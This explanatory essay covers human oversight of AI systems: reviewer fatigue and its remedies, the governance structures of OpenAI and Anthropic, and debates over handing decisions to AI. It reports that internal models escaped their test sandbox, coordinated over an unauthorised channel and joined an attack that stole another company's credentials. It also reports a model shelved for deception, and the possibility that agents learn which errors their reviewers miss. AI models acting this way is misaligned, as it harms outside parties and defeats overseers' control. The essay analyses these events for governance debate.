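Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could change the agents themselves. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such plans, which would be even harder to check. An agent could also learn which mistakes its user tends to miss.

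The evidence for approval fatigue and overreliance is fairly good, but much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from tasks other than supervising agents. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a small study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not something researchers have measured in a deployed system.

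People may also adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are improving.

### Spreading oversight across an organisation

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They do not expect one person watching a screen to catch everything. The overseer needs to understand when to act and have the power to do so. Otherwise an organisation creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to prevent it.

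In their example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's scan report. Developers look at many reports together and retrain the system if its accuracy falls. A compliance officer checks patient reports and can order retraining. If the radiologist is tired and approves a bad report, the developers might still notice a pattern of similar errors.

This arrangement would also have helped in the Polish job centres, where individual clerks had little reason to challenge the software. But the people at each level often work for the same employer and may face the same pressure to save money. Gaube and colleagues offer a way to design and document oversight but do not establish how well it works in practice.

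### Remedies for tired or unpractised reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. Aviation offers some evidence on this. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Those who said they often let their minds wander while the automation was flying did worse. This suggests practice should include the thinking as well as the physical routine, though it does not show how much practice is enough.

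Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. They may also improve attention, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. In later experiments, showing people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses. Airport scanners already show staff false images of weapons for similar reasons.

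An employer can tell good reviewers from poor ones by planting a small number of errors in their cases. Suppose it plants 20 errors and requires a reviewer to catch at least 16 to pass. Someone who normally catches 90% of errors has about a 96% chance of passing, while someone who catches half has a 0.6% chance. If one case in a hundred were a test, a reviewer who handles 500 cases a week would see 20 planted errors in four weeks.

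Rotation and breaks have a longer history. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a dial for rare movements missed more of them after the first half-hour. European airports therefore normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes at a time. But in 2020 Daniela Buser and colleagues found that professional screeners' detection did not decline over an hour. The need for breaks may depend on the task, and neither result shows that moving people between jobs preserves their skills over months or years.

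Deliberate delay means making people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

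Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to remove targets that reward fast approval, and to stop people from granting approvals they profit from. They accept that measuring reviewers has risks. An employer could use the data to punish staff, or reviewers might learn to look busy by waiting before they click. Most of these remedies take time or money, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to cut such expenses.

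### When a human reviewer makes decisions worse

Human review can reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. In another 2024 study, doctors using the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. AI models have improved a lot since then.

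Victoria Angelova and co-authors found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

As a system becomes more accurate, human review can start to add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 loan applications, and a reviewer who checks every refusal catches half of the wrongful ones but mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones. If 20% of the refusals are wrong, the reviewer fixes 1,000 errors and adds 160. If only 2% are wrong, the reviewer fixes 100 and adds 196, which leaves 96 more errors than if no one had reviewed the refusals.

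Review on request does better in the same example. Suppose 100 of the 200 people wrongly refused ask for a review, as do 400 of those rightly refused. The same reviewer fixes 50 errors and adds 8, so the number of errors falls from 200 to 158. People who ask are more likely than average to have a real complaint, and they can point out a fact that the system missed, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The British approach makes some sense for accurate systems, but in this example 100 people remain wrongly refused because they never asked for a review.

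Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that AI systems will become reliable enough to need no human oversight. They argue that failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs, and that training on users' preferences can reward answers that merely sound good. Their argument is more convincing for open-ended work than for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, where a well-tested system may need little case-by-case review. Even for narrow tasks, somebody has to decide what the system should be used to achieve and take responsibility when it harms someone.

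An accurate system also makes it hard to know whether its reviewers are still checking decisions carefully. If they overturn three decisions in ten thousand, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A company that counts only the overturned decisions can't tell which, and either way it will be tempted to stop paying for the review.

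## OpenAI's nonprofit control and other checks inside AI companies

A company that finds human review too slow can usually cut it back, because it employs the reviewers. OpenAI's founders set up a more ambitious check in 2015 by putting the whole organisation under a board with no duty to make money for anyone.

### A nonprofit that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, with no shareholders who could demand profits. OpenAI now describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

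Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It also supplied the computers OpenAI ran on.

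The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on who sat on it.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying without giving details that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a new laboratory, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, so the staff would also lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four left the board.

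The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone keep working for OpenAI or investing in it. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same research for ordinary shareholders, outside any nonprofit's control.

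The directors probably made their position worse by explaining so little. In 2024 Helen Toner, another of the four, said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Some employees might have stayed if they had heard this on the first day, though they would still have had shares to sell. The dismissal did keep Altman off the board until March 2024, when a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

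OpenAI's employees had leverage because the company needed their work, and they used that leverage to defeat a check. In Venice, by contrast, the nobles whom the doge relied on wanted to limit his power.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

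Starting as a nonprofit then constrained OpenAI in a way its 2023 board had not. State attorneys general supervise charities and their assets, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object to its restructuring. It dropped its first plan in May 2025, and both states accepted a revised one that October.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the powers the nonprofit keeps. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider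 only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and to meet the attorney general's staff regularly. It cannot end the agreement without California's written consent.

The nonprofit could still choose to give up its control. It would have to give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice, which leaves time to object or sue under charity law, but the agreement doesn't give the Attorney General a veto. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people would have been requesting and granting permission.

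Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original proposal, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than that proposal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board tried to do so in 2023, but the outcome mostly supports Weissman's point.

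### What investors gained

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits and allowed OpenAI to sell shares to the public. The nonprofit received 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. OpenAI therefore depends less on a single partner than it did in 2023.

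Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-times cap, they could have taken out at most $1 trillion.

| Total profits shared out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake than with the cap unless profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. The cap mattered most in the extreme case where an AI company takes over a large part of the economy, which is also the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

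### How the safety committee used its powers

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) took this as encouraging, but noted that nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed or why.

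A more serious test came that summer. In May, models that OpenAI was still training escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. About 1,200 AI agents then shared messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

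It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee also has authority over the development of models, though it can act during training only if staff tell it what is going wrong. In this case, the company's software for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on the tests.

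The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement with California also required that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board, but in September OpenAI had not named one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This is in tension with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the last word on safety.

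### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. In 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares. The shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees own no part of the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they do not profit from a higher share price.

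Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US law requires before a listing, divides control between the trust and the seven founders. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

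The trust's influence comes almost entirely through its choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management under the filing. Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, with no special rule for safety.

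A right to elect most of the board is also of little use while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So for about five months the trust's directors were not a majority, even though the trust had the legal right to elect one.

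The rules for overriding the trust have been hard to determine. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The October filing added a class of employee shares that votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

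On that reading, Anthropic's rules formally allow roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive defeated the board. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors, and it may prevent a similar crisis because everyone knows in advance who would win. It does not help if founders and staff agree that a safety measure costs too much.

The trustees choose their own successors, which keeps the appointments away from shareholders. They serve one-year terms but also decide on renewals, so the expiry gives nobody else the leverage that Parliament gets from a tax that lapses. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that they have to notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt from the stock exchange's usual independence rules because the trust controls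 the board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

After the listing, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Both also sell it computing power. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at roughly $900 billion, and notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence Anthropic's decisions. Still, directors who wanted to stop selling a dangerous model would have to consider how to pay for computing without the revenue from that model.

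### Rules a company can rewrite alone

Some of these checks need an outsider's agreement before anyone can remove them. Others last only as long as the company wants them.

| Check | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI and the attorney general together |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors, after giving California notice |
| The trust's power over Anthropic's board | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
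| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI, though California can fine it for breaking the current version |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI alone |

The last two are OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous models. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can change its framework but has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

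In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework, which includes a promise to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical abilities. The older framework also applies to models OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it has released. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so the rules most relevant to that incident are largely ones OpenAI can rewrite without anyone else's permission.

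A company may still follow its own rules when doing so is expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

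This is good evidence that internal tests can change a major decision. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers do not want a model that deceives them, and the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier. The delay was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Internal checks would face a harder test with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people. Competition makes such restraint more expensive, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does.

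### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

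The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reasons to protect secrets, and employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may tell evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators.

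Three researchers also have much less leverage than the 700 employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023, because the company could replace these three but could not have continued normally without the 700.

### What METR could and could not publish about Anthropic

On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of misalignment in its models causing a catastrophe was low.

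METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause the harm in question. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If METR is right, the main reason for the low risk will weaken as the models improve.

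METR could publish these conclusions, but not all of the evidence behind them. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore do not know what went wrong in those examples or how often.

An outside reviewer with private access can correct a company's overly favourable public account, as METR did here. But METR cannot delay a model. It can only publish its opinion and hope that directors, customers or governments act on it. They have not seen the monitoring failures themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's account of them.

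## The dispute over whether checks can hold once human labour is not needed

Doges, kings and chief executives have all depended on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect checks to weaken once AI removes that dependence. Their critics think people would still have property and votes, and would have AI systems to help them use both. No large society has ever run without human labour, so there is no direct evidence on who is right.

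### Living from capital

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, set out several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he called very rough notes. He accepts that people would no longer earn wages if machines did all the work, but argues that the income would go to the machines' owners, whom he expects to be people. They could have AI systems invest the money, so they would not need to understand the new economy themselves.

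AI systems might instead earn wages and save them. Davidson doubts they could save much, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of a system, and competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Kulveit replied in a comment on the post that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so the state would matter more once people lived on investments or taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but losing property would do more harm once people had no wages to fall back on and no labour to withhold in protest.

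Owning part of a company may also bring little control over it. Members of the public can now buy shares in Anthropic, for example, but together they have fewer votes than the founders. If everyone lived on the income from shares like these, Davidson could be right about people's income while a few founders still made most of the decisions.

### The case for markets and democracy

*Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib, argues that markets and elected governments can handle even the far future. It compares today's fears with Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx saw real dangers, including downward pressure on wages, but did not foresee how markets and voters would respond. Wages rose, and democracies built welfare states.

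Goldstein and Salib identify what the standard arguments for markets and democracy assume, and ask whether AI would make each assumption false.

| Argument | What it assumes | What they expect with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prices gather information | People reveal what they want by choosing what to buy | Still true, even if a central planner had powerful AI |
| Markets put resources to good use | Governments can correct problems such as monopoly and pollution | Often easier, because AI makes bargaining and monitoring cheaper |
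| Competition produces inventions | There is more to discover | Probably still true |
| Votes pool knowledge | Each voter is right more often than chance | Less important, because individual predictions become very accurate |
| Elected leaders provide public goods | Leaders need support from a majority | No obvious change |
| Democracy makes promises to the poor believable | The rich fear a revolution | Uncertain |
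| Elections correct mistakes | Voters can tell when things are going badly | More valuable, because the range of possible futures is wider |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | Groups have to deal with one another | More valuable, because there are more kinds of minds |

The claim about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behaviour by the number of supporters they need. A dictator who needs 500 generals can buy each a mansion, but a president who needs 50 million votes can't afford that, so roads and schools are a cheaper way to win support. On this theory, leaders who need the votes of a majority have to please them whether or not those people have jobs.

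That helps only if votes still decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib describe democracy partly as a way for the rich to avoid revolution, and admit that advanced surveillance might remove that threat. But they argue that new technology could also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, so leaders would have more to fear. This is not very reassuring, since people could use the same weapons against one another. They also suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might bargain with rulers for redistribution, though people would benefit only if the agents sought it for them as well as for themselves.

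The comparison with Marx has a similar weakness. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that rich countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolution. The workers who might have revolted could also stop production by striking. The industrial era is good evidence that societies can correct themselves in ways nobody predicts, but they did so while employers and armies needed large numbers of people.

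Goldstein and Salib can argue that if AI displaced most workers, a large majority of voters would be asking for redistribution, and an elected government would find them hard to ignore. Wiens and colleagues found that resource income does not shorten the life of existing democracies, which also supports Goldstein and Salib, though those democracies still needed workers and soldiers.

### Whether human work would lose its value

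Goldstein and Salib also question whether AI would make human work worthless. Even if AI were better at every task, people might still find well-paid jobs as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses than doing those jobs.

Suppose an hour of computing can either produce $1,000 worth of drug research or translate 50 pages. Each translated page then costs $20 in lost research. Someone who translates five pages an hour saves $100 worth of computing, and so could earn up to $100 an hour. But if so much computing becomes available that an extra hour of it adds only $10 worth of research, the translator's hour is worth only $1.

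Wages could also fall below what people need to live if AI and people compete for the same scarce inputs, such as land and energy. Goldstein and Salib think economists need to study these effects much more closely before anyone predicts the end of paid work. This is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role.

High wages would not necessarily preserve workers' leverage, though. If the translator went on strike, the employer could replace each hour of lost work with six more minutes of computing time. Translators as a group could do serious damage only if their work were a large part of the economy.

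### Who could tax or seize AI wealth

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison between a state funded by AI taxes and an oil state. They point out that the theory of rentier states concerned income from abroad, not taxes on businesses at home. If citizens owned the AI systems and paid tax on the profits, they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike now. Only owners would have this leverage, so it would protect most people only if most people owned a meaningful share.

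Goldstein and Salib argue that voters could cope even if one private company owned all the AI, because a majority could tax it heavily, regulate it, or take it over and share the proceeds. Their argument relies partly on voters being able to take owners' property, whereas Davidson's relies on owners keeping it. A moderate tax could be compatible with both arguments, but a government strong enough to seize the largest company in the world might not protect small investors either.

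Carvalho describes how AI companies might become too powerful for voters to tax. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies lighter rules. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, and national security work ties them closely to the state. Eventually they could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho likens to a national strike.

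Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. It depends on the leading companies staying well ahead, because a country that can cheaply switch to another supplier has little to fear from a threat to cut it off. Prices and market shares will give some indication of whether the companies are keeping that lead.

How governments treat people who live on investments or public payments would also be evidence in this dispute. If elected governments taxed AI profits heavily and kept paying citizens through a budget crisis, that would support Goldstein and Salib. If they cut those payments but left the largest owners alone, that would support Kulveit's doubts. Alaska has already halved its oil dividend when money ran short.

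### Whether competition forces people to give up control

Davidson thinks competition gives people a reason to let AI do the work, but not to give AI the profits. An owner could compete by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible without checking in, and still keep everything it earned. If the system is loyal, the owner has given up day-to-day decisions but can still change its instructions.

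Kulveit doubts that the people at the top have that much freedom now. A chief executive who refuses to pursue growth may lose the job to someone who will, so executives often serve the company's interests more than their own. Kulveit expects a company's AI systems to follow its institutional interests in the same way.

Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them all. They could see the danger, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the same notes, he makes the best case he can against his own argument. There might be about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of executives and officials with a say in decisions. Two countries might want their AI systems to make a binding agreement. Each system would have to inspect the other's code and training data to trust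 it, but neither country would allow this for fear of leaking secrets.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he expected. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because he expects power to be in fewer hands, so that fewer people would have to agree. But if he is right, the concentration of power that keeps humanity from losing control altogether also leaves most people without influence.

Some people who build AI already think competition is overriding institutional checks. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), observed that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they originally intended. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Comparing similar companies that do and don't require human approval for important decisions would provide better evidence. If the companies that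 require it kept their customers, competition would look less decisive. An agreement between rival AI companies that allowed inspections, and held when one of them was ahead, would be even stronger evidence for Davidson's view.

### Rule by a few people, or by nobody

Davidson guesses that a world in which AI reliably does what people want, yet everyone loses power, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

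Carvalho also worries mainly about a human elite. He thinks an elite that no longer needed workers would have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. He compares the possible result to the way colonialism devastated indigenous cultures and ways of life.

A small elite could still lose control later. Rulers might knowingly accept their AI systems taking over in a century if they stay rich and powerful until then. Davidson answers that loyal systems would keep serving the rulers' wishes after the handover. That may be right, but rulers who care little about the distant future have less reason to make sure their systems would do so.

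These outcomes call for different checks. Limits on a president or a company's owners could slow the concentration of power, but they would do little against a process that nobody is directing. If Davidson is right, the more urgent task is to stop one person from ruling alone, a problem the Venetian nobles faced with their own members.

### Whom AI advisers would help

Davidson hopes that truthful AI advisers would warn people before they made a disastrous choice. Each citizen could have an adviser that understood new laws and argued for their political interests. This would help if laws became too complex for people to follow, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise.

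An adviser supplies information, but a check also needs a sanction. A tenant might learn exactly how a new housing law will hurt her and still have no way to stop it. Advisers could do more by helping people act together, for example by finding thousands of tenants with the same complaint, drafting their lawsuit and organising their votes. Governments and landlords would have advisers too, so the result would depend partly on whose advisers were better.

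Those already in power may have an advantage here. Castro cites an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic described employees' doubts about whether some internal models could ever be safely released. If the strongest systems stay inside companies, or go only to governments, citizens will have to rely on weaker ones. Davidson's view would be more plausible if the gap between public and private models shrank, since a growing gap would benefit those who already hold power.

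People must also be willing to buy truthful advice. Arguing against his own view, Davidson imagines companies selling AI that flatters people because they enjoy it, and most users coming to treat warnings from more honest systems as personal attacks. But he expects commercial pressure against honesty to be limited, since users can check many answers and company staff would want accurate advice themselves.

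Kulveit thinks Davidson's post treats people's preferences as too fixed. Davidson expects people to keep shaping culture because they would have the money to choose what to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture shapes those choices. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he says influence Elon Musk's thinking even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, but the owners might care more about selling advertisements than about their audience's judgement.

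Researchers could test part of this now by asking widely used assistants about policies that would benefit the assistants' developers, and comparing the answers with those of independent experts. They could also track whether users who get frank advice keep using the assistant or switch to one that agrees with them.

### Whether warnings would come in time

A gradual loss of influence would give people years to notice, whereas a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond. Davidson therefore suggests leaving much of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help.

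A gradual loss of influence may be harder to notice than he expects. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Sam Altman described a future in which people rely on AI systems they do not understand and society drifts in a strange direction without anyone intending harm (The Washington Times, 2025). There might be no single event that makes people demand a response. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% thought it would affect their own job.

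People could also notice the problem but be too weak to fix it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start pushing for a reform when their leverage has fallen to 70% of its original level, and that the reform takes five years and needs at least half the original leverage to succeed. If leverage falls by 5% a year, about 54% of the original level will be left after five years, which is just enough. If it falls by 10% a year, only 41% will be left. A slow decline therefore does not guarantee enough time, especially if people wait for strong evidence before they act.

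The best evidence would be how quickly governments reverse small losses. If a legislature learned that officials were approving automated decisions without reading them, and restored proper review within a year or two, Davidson's confidence would look reasonable. In England, ministers dropped the plan for judge-alone trials within a year of announcing it, but the EU postponed its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI before they took effect.

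### Whether people should hand over some decisions

Davidson objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might get them more of what they want. He compares having humans make every big decision to letting a ten-year-old make them.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned, and when the rest of humanity would have agreed to let it choose.

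There is a good case for handing AI decisions that people can check and take back. A hospital could let AI choose drug doses, compare patients' results with those of patients whose doses doctors chose, and stop if the results got worse. Letting AI run a country permanently would be much riskier, because nobody could vote it out if people had misjudged its goals. Davidson's comparison with a child also leaves out that children grow up and take over their own decisions.

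Goldstein and Salib suggest an arrangement that leaves decisions to people. An AI system could think through moral and political questions and argue publicly for its conclusions, but it would have no special power to impose them. They suspect it might struggle to persuade anyone if its ideas were very unusual. People would sometimes reject good advice under this arrangement, and those who care mostly about results may not think self-government is worth that.

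### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

The public dispute was about "handover", or letting AI direct society's future. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had quietly accepted handover because people thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In November, he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own view, not OpenAI's.

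On 25 November, Madison Mills of Axios described a similar view inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Mills reported that some employees believe people will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

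Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. In his post, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Castro reports that Amodei also named cases where companies may need to slow down or stop, including automation that severely disrupts jobs and AI that helps build its successors without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building.

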